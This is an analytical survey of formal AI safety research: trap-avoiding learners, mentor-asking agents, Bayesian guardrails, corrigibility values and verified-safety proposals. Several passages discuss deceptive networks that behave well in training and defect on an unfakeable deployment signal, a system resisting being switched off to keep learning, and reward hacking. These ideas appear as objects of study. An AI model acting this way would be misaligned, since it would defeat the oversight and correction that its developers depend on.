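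Michael Cohen raised a different doubt. A step in Kosoy's proof discards all states that the agent can't reach from its starting state, and Cohen suspected that this limits the theorem to ergodic environments, in which an agent can get from any state to any other. Such environments have no traps, so the theorem would be useless for its main purpose. Kosoy didn't answer him there, but the objection seems mistaken. The step requires a path from the start to each state but not a path back, so it allows states that the agent can enter but never leave. The theorem's scope is still limited, since Kosoy expects it to extend well beyond finite environments but not to arbitrary ones.

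Another critic thinks the main difficulty is having the right hypotheses. Kosoy replies that the list should resemble a universal prior, which favours simple hypotheses but excludes hardly any, and that any highly capable AI will need something similar anyway. Such an AI will also need to model people, he argues, so including the advisor adds little difficulty. This is reasonable for an idealized agent, though an infinite list gives no rate of learning. A universal prior isn't enough by itself, because the theorem requires the advisor to be sane under every hypothesis. The designers therefore have to exclude the hypothesis that button A is fatal and the advisor will press it anyway. Otherwise, the agent could learn nothing from her choice of A about which button is safe.

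### Acting on the worst plausible model

In 2020 Cohen and Marcus Hutter proposed a pessimistic agent. It plans as if the worst of its still-plausible models of the world were true, and defers to a mentor when no action looks worth taking. In the two-button example, either button might be fatal, so the agent defers. Pessimism alone would keep it from ever pressing either one, but watching the mentor gives it the information it needs to act.

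The pessimistic agent's safety depends on the true model being one of the plausible ones. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) notes that Bayesian methods of this kind require the prior to contain the true model or an approximation to it, and the agent to be able to compute or approximate its posterior. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) adds that reward guarantees in this line of work don't account for damage the agent has already done, so the safety guarantee has to come from the pessimism.

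*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) studies how a cautious Bayesian could screen another agent's actions. The Bayesian considers a set of theories, one of which is true, but doesn't know which one. Most of the theories may miss a danger that the true one predicts, but the highest risk estimate from any theory is always at least as high as the true theory's. A guardrail could therefore reject any action for which the highest estimate is above an acceptable level. Some theories predict harm from almost every action, so the guardrail has to drop theories that the evidence has made implausible, without dropping the true one.

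Bayes' rule limits how implausible the truth can come to look. Let $i^*$ be the true theory, $P(i^*)$ its prior probability, and $W_t$ one divided by its posterior probability after $t$ observations. A new observation $z$ multiplies $W_t$ by $m(z)/p^*(z)$, where $m(z)$ is the probability that the Bayesian gave to $z$ and $p^*(z)$ is the true probability. On average, this factor is

$$\sum_z p^*(z)\,\frac{m(z)}{p^*(z)} = \sum_z m(z) \le 1,$$

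so $W_t$ doesn't rise on average. A positive quantity with this property has at most a probability $\delta$ of ever reaching $1/\delta$ times its starting value. So with probability at least $1-\delta$, the posterior probability of the truth never falls below $\delta P(i^*)$, however long the evidence continues.

The guardrail ranks the theories by posterior probability and keeps each one whose probability is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined probability of itself and all theories ranked above it. If $\alpha < \delta P(i^*)$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the true theory is always among those kept. The real chance of harm is then never greater than the highest chance under any of these theories.

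Suppose three theories have posterior probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and give an action a 0.1%, 2% and 60% chance of causing harm. The average chance of harm is about 0.9%. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the guardrail drops the third theory and gives a bound of 2%. With $\alpha = 0.005$, it keeps all three and the bound is 60%. If the third theory is true and had a prior probability of 0.2, the threshold for a 95% guarantee is $0.05 \times 0.2 = 0.01$, so only the smaller $\alpha$ is low enough. If the true theory had a prior probability of zero, no positive $\alpha$ would be low enough.

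Bengio and colleagues have a simpler result for independent observations from a fixed source, where the posterior probability of the true theory approaches 1. After enough data, the theory with the highest product of posterior probability and predicted probability of harm gives an upper bound on the true probability of harm, though the theorem doesn't specify how much data is enough. The true theory again needs a positive prior probability, because otherwise, as Berk showed, the posterior concentrates on false theories.

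The cautious set also helps with tampering. One theory might predict when harm occurs, and another when the AI's records show harm. As long as the records are accurate, no evidence can favour either theory, so with a small enough $\alpha$ the guardrail will probably keep both. If tampering with the records is also harmful under the theory about actual harm, the guardrail can block even the first attempt. An agent that adopted only the more probable theory might allow it.

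### What the guardrail costs

Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails in a game with ten arms. A hidden string of ten binary digits determined the average reward of each arm, and the game ended in an explosion if a reward was too high. Each game lasted at most 25 steps. Over that many steps, even a 10% risk of explosion per step gives a 93% chance of an explosion.

With a very small $\alpha$, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions but little reward. With $\alpha$ close to 1, it rarely rejected anything, and explosions were frequent. At values in between, it did a little better or a little worse than a guardrail that averaged the theories' predictions. The agent gave each of the 1,024 possible strings the same prior probability, so a 95% guarantee would require an $\alpha$ below about 0.00005. The true string was always among the 1,024, so the experiment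 measured how much reward was lost to caution but didn't test what happens when the true string is missing.

Even a lot of data may not rule out every simple theory under which a harmless action is dangerous, and this can make an agent too cautious. Bengio and colleagues leave open how to limit this overcaution, but suggest that a mentor could help by demonstrating safe behaviour, as in Cohen and Hutter's work. Bengio and colleagues also hope for bounds that need only a partial description of the world, as incomplete models do.

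### Why occasional questions may not be enough

Plaut and his co-authors take a different approach, in which the agent has no prior over environments at all. In the 2024 paper by Plaut and colleagues, the agent receives an input $x_t$ in each of $T$ rounds and either chooses an action or asks a mentor, who shows what she would do. Each action has some probability $\mu_t(x_t, y_t)$ of avoiding catastrophe in that round. The agent never learns these probabilities, since in real life people see only whether a catastrophe has happened. Its regret is the mentor's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe minus its own:

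$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,\pi^m(x_t)) - \prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,y_t),$$

where $\pi^m$ is the mentor's policy. The goal is for both this regret and the share of rounds with questions to approach zero as $T$ grows.

Without help the task is hopeless, as with the two buttons. Plaut and colleagues prove the stronger result that even if the agent does ask for help, its worst-case regret approaches 1 when the share of rounds in which it asks goes to zero. This means that in the worst case the agent almost certainly causes a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided, even if similar inputs carry similar risks.

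The proof divides the inputs between 0 and 1 into many small sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other is slightly risky, and the agent can't infer the answer for one section from the answers for others. Suppose there are a million rounds, 10,000 sections and 1,000 questions. At least 9,000 sections never get a question, and in those the agent can only guess, so it chooses the wrong action in about 450,000 rounds. If the risk of a wrong action averages 1 in 40,000, the agent's chance of getting through all the rounds is about $e^{-11.25}$, or 1 in 77,000. The number of sections has to be between the number of questions and the number of rounds. With many more sections, the risks would have to be so small that they no longer added up to a catastrophe.

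### What takes the prior's place

In this construction, the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated. Plaut and colleagues obtain a positive result by assuming that her policy belongs to a known class of policies that an agent could learn if mistakes were harmless. One measure of a class is its VC dimension, the largest number of inputs for which the class contains every possible combination of actions. For example, the policies that take one action below some threshold temperature and another above it form a class with a VC dimension of 1. The theorem requires either a finite VC dimension and inputs that don't concentrate too heavily in any small region, or a finite Littlestone dimension, which is a stricter condition on the class.

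They also assume local generalization, meaning that the mentor's answer for one input is nearly as safe for a similar input:

$$|\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x)) - \mu_t(x,\pi^m(x'))| \le L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert.$$

If she would operate on someone with a 3 mm spot on an X-ray, operating is probably also appropriate for an otherwise similar patient with a 3.1 mm spot. $L$ is the maximum rate at which the risk can grow with distance, and the agent doesn't need to know it.

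The algorithm uses a standard learner to predict what the mentor would do, and asks her some questions at random to train it. For each prediction, the agent finds the closest earlier input for which the mentor gave that answer. If that input is more than a distance $\varepsilon$ away, the agent asks the mentor, and otherwise it follows the prediction. A wrong prediction can therefore add at most $L\varepsilon$ to the chance of catastrophe, and the learner's guarantee limits the number of wrong predictions.

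Plaut and colleagues' 2025 paper gives the following rates for inputs with $n$ dimensions, leaving out logarithms and factors that don't depend on $T$:

$$\text{regret} \sim T^{-1/(2n+2)}, \qquad \text{questions} \sim T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}.$$

With one dimension, $L = 1$ and a million rounds, the agent asks roughly 32,000 questions at random and another 1,000 or so about unfamiliar inputs. It makes about 32 wrong predictions, each of which adds at most 0.001 to the chance of catastrophe, so the regret is about 0.03. With ten dimensions, it has to ask in about half of all rounds, and the regret is about 0.5. Lowering the regret to 0.03 would take about $10^{33}$ rounds. The 2024 algorithm had a slightly lower regret but asked more questions.

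Avoiding catastrophe doesn't usually make an agent useful, and the 2024 paper left open whether an agent could also earn a high reward when its actions have permanent effects and nobody resets the world. The 2025 paper proves that the same algorithm can. Because the agent never observes the risks, its behaviour can't depend on them, so one guarantee covers every pattern of risk that satisfies local generalization. The proof applies this guarantee to patterns that describe which states an action leads to. The agent therefore reaches nearly the same kinds of states as the mentor would. It also acts nearly as she would there, so it earns nearly the same reward. The loss in total reward is at most about $T$ times the earlier regret, which comes to 3% per step in the one-dimensional example.

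### Is this weaker than a correct prior?

The agent doesn't need a list of possible environments or probabilities over them, but it does need a class of policies in which at least one predicts the mentor perfectly. Plaut and colleagues call this condition realizability. The proof relies heavily on it, because the standard bounds on wrong predictions would otherwise be too weak for the theorem about reward. Each policy also gives exactly one action per state, so no policy in such a class can match a doctor who treats two identical patients differently.

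However, nobody has to know why the mentor's choices are safe, which is the main advantage over delegative reinforcement learning. But the agent only learns to do about as well as the mentor. If she often causes catastrophes, low regret doesn't make the agent safe, and Plaut and colleagues suggest that people should perhaps avoid a high-stakes application if they can't find a mentor who is almost always safe.

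The measure of distance also has to reflect knowledge about danger. If the risk jumps at exactly 3 mm, local generalization fails when the input is only the size of the spot. Plaut and colleagues answer that spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm would be very different under a better description. The agent doesn't need to know this description, but it needs the distances the description implies. In the earlier medical example, two patients who differ only in taking blood thinners would have to count as far apart. An agent whose measure of distance ignored blood thinners would be in much the same position as one with no hypothesis about them.

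Real agents aren't yet good at recognizing unfamiliar situations. Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* describes experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which an agent has to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent collected it about 95% of the time. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the right-hand wall. They then let the agent ask a mentor to take over, and compared ways of deciding when to ask. Several established methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs did no better than asking at random at the start of a level. The most successful method was to ask with a fixed probability at every step, which makes a request more likely the longer a level lasts. Plaut points out that this works only because running to the wall does no harm in the game.

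A mentor may also be unavailable. Plaut summarizes a 2026 result with Liaw for an agent that can choose a safe fallback, worth 0, instead of acting on what it learned in training. The agent knows how far each situation is from its training, and acting is worth more than 0 in fully familiar situations. If the value of acting can fall by at most 1 per unit of distance, the agent can't lose more than 0.1 by acting in a situation 0.1 units away. It can therefore try acting in situations near its training and gradually learn where acting is better than the fallback, and its average regret approaches zero. The theorem assumes that situations arrive independently from a fixed distribution and that the fallback is always safe. The two-button trap has no such fallback.

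### The same trap for three agents

Suppose a machine has three levers, A, B and C. One produces a unit of output, one does nothing and one permanently wrecks the machine. An experienced operator always pulls B, the productive one.

Kosoy's agent and the pessimistic agent each start with six hypotheses, one for each way of assigning the three effects to the levers. Each lever is fatal under some hypothesis, so both agents let the operator act. She pulls B, the machine produces a unit, and both agents then pull B. Plaut's agent also asks the operator and copies her answer, though it never observes the output. A guardrail like that of Bengio and colleagues would have no operator to watch, so it would block all three levers and leave the machine idle.

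Now suppose B is safe only up to 70 °C. Each degree above that adds 1 percentage point to the chance that pulling B wrecks the machine, so the operator switches to C, which remains harmless. Plaut's agent predicts her answer and asks her unless she has given that answer at a temperature within 2 degrees of the current one. The machine reaches 75 °C after all three agents have watched her only at temperatures below 70 °C.

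| Agent | What it does at 75 °C |
|---|---|
| Kosoy's agent with the six hypotheses | Pulls B, with a 5% risk each time |
| Pessimistic agent with the six hypotheses | Pulls B, with a 5% risk each time |
| Either of these, with added hypotheses on which B becomes dangerous in the heat | Lets the operator act |
| Plaut's agent | Asks the operator and pulls C |

If the temperature stays at 75 °C, an agent that keeps pulling B has a 99% chance of wrecking the machine within 100 pulls. It never defers to the person, because B is safe under all of its remaining hypotheses. Plaut's agent asks for help at 75 °C even though it has no hypothesis about heat. At 71 °C it might still pull B, but local generalization holds here with $L = 0.01$ per degree, so a wrong prediction carries at most a 2% risk of wrecking the machine. If that risk instead jumped from 0 to 100% at 70 °C, the same wrong prediction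 would wreck the machine. And if the agent's measure of similarity left out temperature, the agent would also pull B at 75 °C.

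## Do these guarantees apply to agents that are trained and have limited computation?

The agents at the lever machine follow written rules that use a list of hypotheses or a known class of policies. Developers build today's most capable systems by adjusting the parameters of a large neural network until it scores well, and nobody can extract a list of hypotheses from the trained network. Many of the theorems also don't account for the time an agent needs to work out its next action.

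### Byrnes and Kosoy on learned goals

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who has written at length about Kosoy's programme, explains his doubts using her Hippocratic protocol, in which the AI has to predict what the user will do and how the user will later rate their own prospects. Byrnes accepts that the system is safe if both predictions are accurate enough, but he doubts that anyone can prove they will be.

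Suppose the user is about to type a new idea into an article. To predict how she will judge it later, the AI must already have had the same idea and worked out its consequences. Byrnes argues that a program that only adjusts the probabilities on a list of hypotheses will never be able to do this. A capable system would have to choose which thoughts to pursue and learn from the useful ones, much as a player learns to win a video game. Such a system has its own goals, which may differ from the objective its designers set. Researchers call this the inner alignment problem. Even a system whose only goal is to understand a subject better might realize that it will learn more if nobody can switch it off.

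A general proof is hard to find because learners may develop bad goals. If a kind of learner does so unless it has a particular safeguard, and bad goals lead to low scores, no theorem can guarantee high scores for all learners of that kind. The proof has to assume the safeguard is present, but published proofs of regret bounds don't address such failures.

He also suggests treating the ideal agent in Kosoy's theorems about Bayesian agents as a benchmark and proving how close a practical algorithm comes to it. Kosoy makes the stronger claim that any reasonable reinforcement learning algorithm must have average regret that goes to zero in the limit for some natural prior. In her view this includes algorithms that train deep networks, although nobody yet knows how to describe the right prior or how fast the regret shrinks. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* even describes it as plausible that transformers,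 the networks behind current language models, already learn in line with a rich but manageable prior.

Kosoy's claim is a sensible test of whether a learner is any good, but it is weaker than a safety guarantee because the regret is averaged over the prior. If the average regret is 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, the agent could still have a regret of 1 in an environment with a prior probability of 0.001. The upper bound on regret in the real environment is the average divided by that environment's prior probability, which nobody knows for a trained network.

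### When training finds a deceptive model first

In the comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Kosoy discussed a related problem with a researcher who co-wrote the paper that introduced the term "inner alignment". The researcher was most worried about a network that has its own goal but behaves well in training so that it can pursue the goal later. Tests may not expose it, because it can wait for a signal that testers can't fake. The standard example is the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody is known to have factored.

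Kosoy suggested training the network entirely in artificial worlds, drawn at random from a prior that favours simple ones. If the real world also has some probability under this prior, designers can treat it as one more random draw, and the network can't distinguish deployment from training. If a network gets through $n$ such worlds without failing, its chance of failing in the next one is of the order of $1/n$. After 1,000 worlds without a failure, for example, designers could be 95% confident that the chance was below about 0.3%.

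The critic replied that realizability helps little if training finds a deceptive network before the correct one. He described two networks that both search for actions that serve their goals. The honest network has to encode everything its designers want, while the deceptive one can have almost any goal, since almost any goal gives it a reason to behave well in training. If training favours simple networks, it will tend to produce the deceptive one. Kosoy answered that the objective she had in mind wasn't complicated. She also argued that a network that deceives on purpose must know its prediction is false, so a training process powerful enough to produce it could also produce one that uses this knowledge to abstain.

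Neither side could prove which network training would find. The 2021 essay *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* discusses the argument that a network with its own goals must be more complex than a harmless one, because it needs both a model of the world and a goal. According to the essay, nobody knows how to prove this, and a proof would make the inner alignment problem disappear.

The critic eventually agreed that under Kosoy's definition of realizability, the network can't distinguish training from deployment. But he doubted the assumption would hold in practice, because a competitive system would need text from the internet, from which it would learn the year and how closely people were watching. Kosoy therefore concluded that the weak point was the realizability assumption, not the difference between neural networks and Bayesian agents.

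She seems right about that, and using the assumption also takes a lot of computation. If the prior gives the real world a probability of one in a million, a network could fail there every time and still fail in only one artificial world in a million. To keep its chance of failure in the real world below 1%, designers would have to bring its average failure rate across artificial worlds below one in 100 million, and confirming that would take about 300 million runs without a failure.

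### Planning when mistakes are permanent

An agent with the right hypotheses still has to compute what to do. According to *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, an agent can approach Bayes-optimal performance in polynomial time if its environment has few states and no traps. If there are traps, approximating the Bayes-optimal policy is NP-hard, even with a small number of deterministic hypotheses.

An agent that faces no traps can first find out which hypothesis is true and then plan for that one, but an agent that faces traps may need a single plan that works under as many hypotheses as possible.

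For example, suppose an agent has to set each of 100 switches on a machine once. One of several hundred safety rules applies, but the agent doesn't know which and considers them equally likely. Each rule names a position for three of the switches and requires at least one of the three to be in its named position. A rule might require, for instance, that switch 3 is on, switch 41 is off or switch 77 is on. If the agent breaks the rule that applies, it wrecks the machine.

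If the agent knew the rule, it could easily choose a setting that satisfies it. Since it doesn't, its best chance of success is the largest share of the rules that any one setting satisfies, and there are about $10^{30}$ settings. Finding the best setting is a problem called MAX-3SAT. A random setting satisfies seven eighths of the rules on average. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no efficient algorithm can always do noticeably better, even when some setting satisfies every rule. An agent with limited computation may therefore have to accept a one in eight risk of failure even when a perfectly safe plan exists. If it could repair the machine and try again, two attempts would be enough, one with every switch on and one with every switch off, because each rule is satisfied by at least one of these settings.

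Kosoy notes that NP-hardness does not rule out approximation algorithms with a weaker guarantee, but she does not settle whether the problem is even harder than NP.

Excluding traps doesn't make learning fast either. Suppose a terminal gives a reward for the correct 40-digit binary password and lets the agent start again after a wrong one. The environment is simple to describe, and an agent that knew the password could reach any state in a few dozen steps, but an agent that has to guess needs about half a trillion attempts on average. So no regret bound can grow only moderately with an environment's complexity and the number of steps needed to move between its states.

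### How much communication agreement takes

Asking people what they want also takes time. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, studies $N$ agents, some human and some artificial, who have to agree on $M$ objectives, such as honesty and privacy. Each objective $f_j$ gives a value between 0 and 1 to each of $D$ possible states. The agents have different information about the true state, and they exchange messages about the values they expect. They agree if, for every objective and every pair of agents $i$ and $k$,

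$$\Pr\left(\left|\mathbb{E}_i[f_j] - \mathbb{E}_k[f_j]\right| \le \varepsilon\right) > 1 - \delta.$$

In a CIRL game, both players know the same prior. Nayebi lets each agent start with its own prior and writes $\nu$ for the distance between two priors. However, the hypothesis space is still well specified, because the agents share a finite list of states that includes the true one. Everyone also knows which states the others can tell apart. The agents can still agree on an expectation that is wrong.

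Nayebi proves that in the worst case the agents must exchange a number of bits that grows at least as fast as

$$M N^2 \log(1/\varepsilon),$$

however intelligent they are. He concludes that it is intractable to encode all human values and that people should settle on a small set.

The formula alone only weakly supports this conclusion. For one person, one AI, 1,000 objectives and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, it gives about 27,000 bits, ignoring constant factors, or about a page or two of text. The number of bits becomes prohibitive only if the number of objectives or agents is enormous.

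The number of states is a more serious obstacle. Nayebi has a stronger bound for protocols in which the agents first build a common prior in a particular way and no single bit changes their beliefs too much. It grows as

$$M N^2\left(D\nu + \log(1/\varepsilon)\right).$$

If 100 yes-or-no features describe a state, $D$ is about $10^{30}$. With $\nu = 0.1$, one person and one AI would need about $5 \times 10^{29}$ bits to agree on a single objective. Real conversations can need far fewer bits when one general statement, such as "never share medical records", settles the value of a vast number of states at once. Nayebi recommends exploiting such structure.

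He also analyses agents with limited computation, which estimate each other's beliefs by sampling. For two agents with a shared prior, one objective and very loose requirements, his bound on the number of sampling and evaluation steps has about 19 trillion digits. But this is an upper bound for a particular protocol, so it doesn't prove that agreement must take that long.

A separate lower bound shows that if two agents' beliefs differ only about a hazard that occurs once in a million cases, they need about a million samples before they can expect to notice the difference. Nayebi infers that in a large state space, some reward hacking is inevitable: somewhere, an AI will score well in a way its designers didn't want. He therefore recommends concentrating oversight on the cases where a failure would do the most harm.

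### A short list of ranked values

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, the paper that ranks an impact penalty above the ordinary task, is also by Nayebi. Its full list of values, which replaces a single learned reward, is to wait for approval, keep the off switch usable, tell the truth, avoid irreversible effects and do the task. The agent maximizes

$$\sum_{i=1}^{5}\alpha_i U_i,$$

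where $U_i$ measures each value and the weights $\alpha_i$ are far enough apart to enforce the ranking. $U_1$ is 1 if the agent waits and −1 if it acts without approval or switches itself off.

Suppose the weights are 100, 70, 60, 50 and 1, and the task is worth between −10 and 10. If the agent acts without approval instead of waiting, it loses 200 on the first value. It gains nothing on keeping the switch usable, because waiting already does that. It can gain at most 120 on truthfulness, 50 on side effects and 20 on the task. These gains total at most 190, which is less than 200, so the agent waits.

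In a single round, every optimal policy waits, preserves the switch, tells the truth and keeps side effects to a minimum. The robot in the original off-switch game waited only because the human might know something it didn't. This agent waits even if it is certain that its action is good, so it would still wait if its designers had left the harmful case out of its hypotheses, which is an advantage over CIRL. However, the game's rules guarantee that the agent shuts down if it waits and the human says no, so designers have to build a switch that does this.

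Waiting also helps only if the human decides well. The paper proves that an agent can be corrigible and still harmful on average. Its proof that the agent benefits people assumes that the human refuses any action that seems worse than switching the agent off, given her information, and that the agent is harmless on average when off. To know when to refuse, the human may therefore need the hypothesis that the agent lacks.

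Designers would still have to train the agent to recognize each value. A second theorem bounds the probability of a violation based on the agent's planning error and the largest error in its estimate of the weighted sum. With the weights above and an impact penalty of at least 0.5 for every irreversible action, a perfect planner needs an estimate accurate to within about 0.008 to keep the probability of a violation below 1%.

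This has to hold in every possible history. The paper's abstract refers instead to mean-squared error, which is much easier to keep small. An error of 100 in one history out of a million gives a mean-squared error of only 0.01, but the theorem would then offer no protection. An agent that searches for high scores may well find that one history.

A third theorem covers agents that act over many rounds and create other agents, but its conditions exclude any agent that plans far ahead. The theorem requires certain safety margins between the weights. At a typical discount factor of 0.99, each margin would have to be more than 198 times the largest possible reward in one round, but no margin can be more than twice that reward. The conditions can hold only if the discount factor is below 1/9, which makes a reward two rounds away worth at most about 1.2% of an immediate one.

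An attacker might also replace the agent's values. The paper proves that no program can decide, for every possible agent, whether it will ever violate corrigibility. Such a program could solve the halting problem, because one could run it on an agent that violates corrigibility if and only if some other program halts. Designers can still demand a safety proof for each system and reject any system without one.

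### Writing down a world model and a specification

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose to demand such proofs. Their approach has three components:

- A world model describes how the AI's outputs affect the world.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier proves that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, or puts a limit on the probability that it doesn't.

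As with Kosoy's certificates, nobody has to understand how the AI itself works. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing can't provide the same assurance. They note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safety measures within a day of its release. They also compare AI to bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and engineers reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade once they had better theory.

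Dalrymple and colleagues respond to the objection that the world may be too complicated to model by arguing that a model can include its own uncertainty. Suppose the model is wrong at each step with probability at most $\epsilon$, and the verifier proves that the AI is safe for $n$ steps according to the model. The AI is then actually safe with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. If $\epsilon$ is 0.001, this bound is about 90% over 100 steps but only 37% over 1,000. The bound also depends on having a trustworthy value for $\epsilon$, and that value is itself a claim about the world that could be wrong.

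Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans would need an accurate world model, so if such an AI is possible, an accurate model must be too. This is a good reply to the objection that the world is too chaotic to predict. But people may not be able to read and check the AI's model, and Dalrymple and colleagues concede that accuracy and readability may conflict when modelling human behaviour. They suggest describing people by a set of possible behaviours, much as incomplete models do, and proving that the AI is safe for all of them. The set then has to include what people really do, and if it is very large, hardly any useful action can be proved safe.

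Their last reply is that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. That is true, but explicit assumptions can still be false. In the survey *Towards Safe World Models*, Yu (2026) warns that a model's safety can't be inferred from its predictive accuracy alone, because errors in memory, planning or feedback can also lead to unsafe decisions. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn models that people can analyse formally, and cites work in which the error from simplifying the world can be measured. Such measurements would let designers check part of what the proof assumes.

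The specification can be wrong too. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the person and the world, and people disagree about borderline cases. Designers could instead forbid advice that the chatbot believes is harmful, but they would then need a reliable way to find out what it believes. Engineers routinely write specifications for narrower systems, for example to prove that a robot avoids collisions. Even a perfect proof doesn't protect anyone from a danger that both the model and the specification leave out, such as fumes from the robot's battery.

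### What the UK's research agenda asks for

AISI's *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, calls for guarantees for agents that can run on leading AI developers' hardware. It proposes looking for a prior that favours simple hypotheses and lets an agent compute a Bayes-optimal plan in polynomial time. As the machine with 100 switches shows, unless P = NP, such a prior has to exclude some combinations of traps or give them very long descriptions.

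AISI also asks for an algorithm whose regret grows more slowly than time even if the environment contains traps and lies outside the agent's hypothesis class. The two-button example shows that this is impossible in general, so a solution would need help, such as an advisor or a known safe action, or a more lenient definition of regret. AISI suggests password-guessing games as a test.

Another of its questions concerns rewards that depend on things an agent never observes, such as suffering. If the agent can't identify the true reward $R^*$, AISI asks whether it could at least find limits

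$$\underline{R} \le R^* \le \overline{R}$$

that are tight enough to rule out catastrophic actions. An agent could then reject any action whose lower limit was disastrous without ever learning how good the other actions were. It would still need some reason to believe that the true reward lies between the limits.
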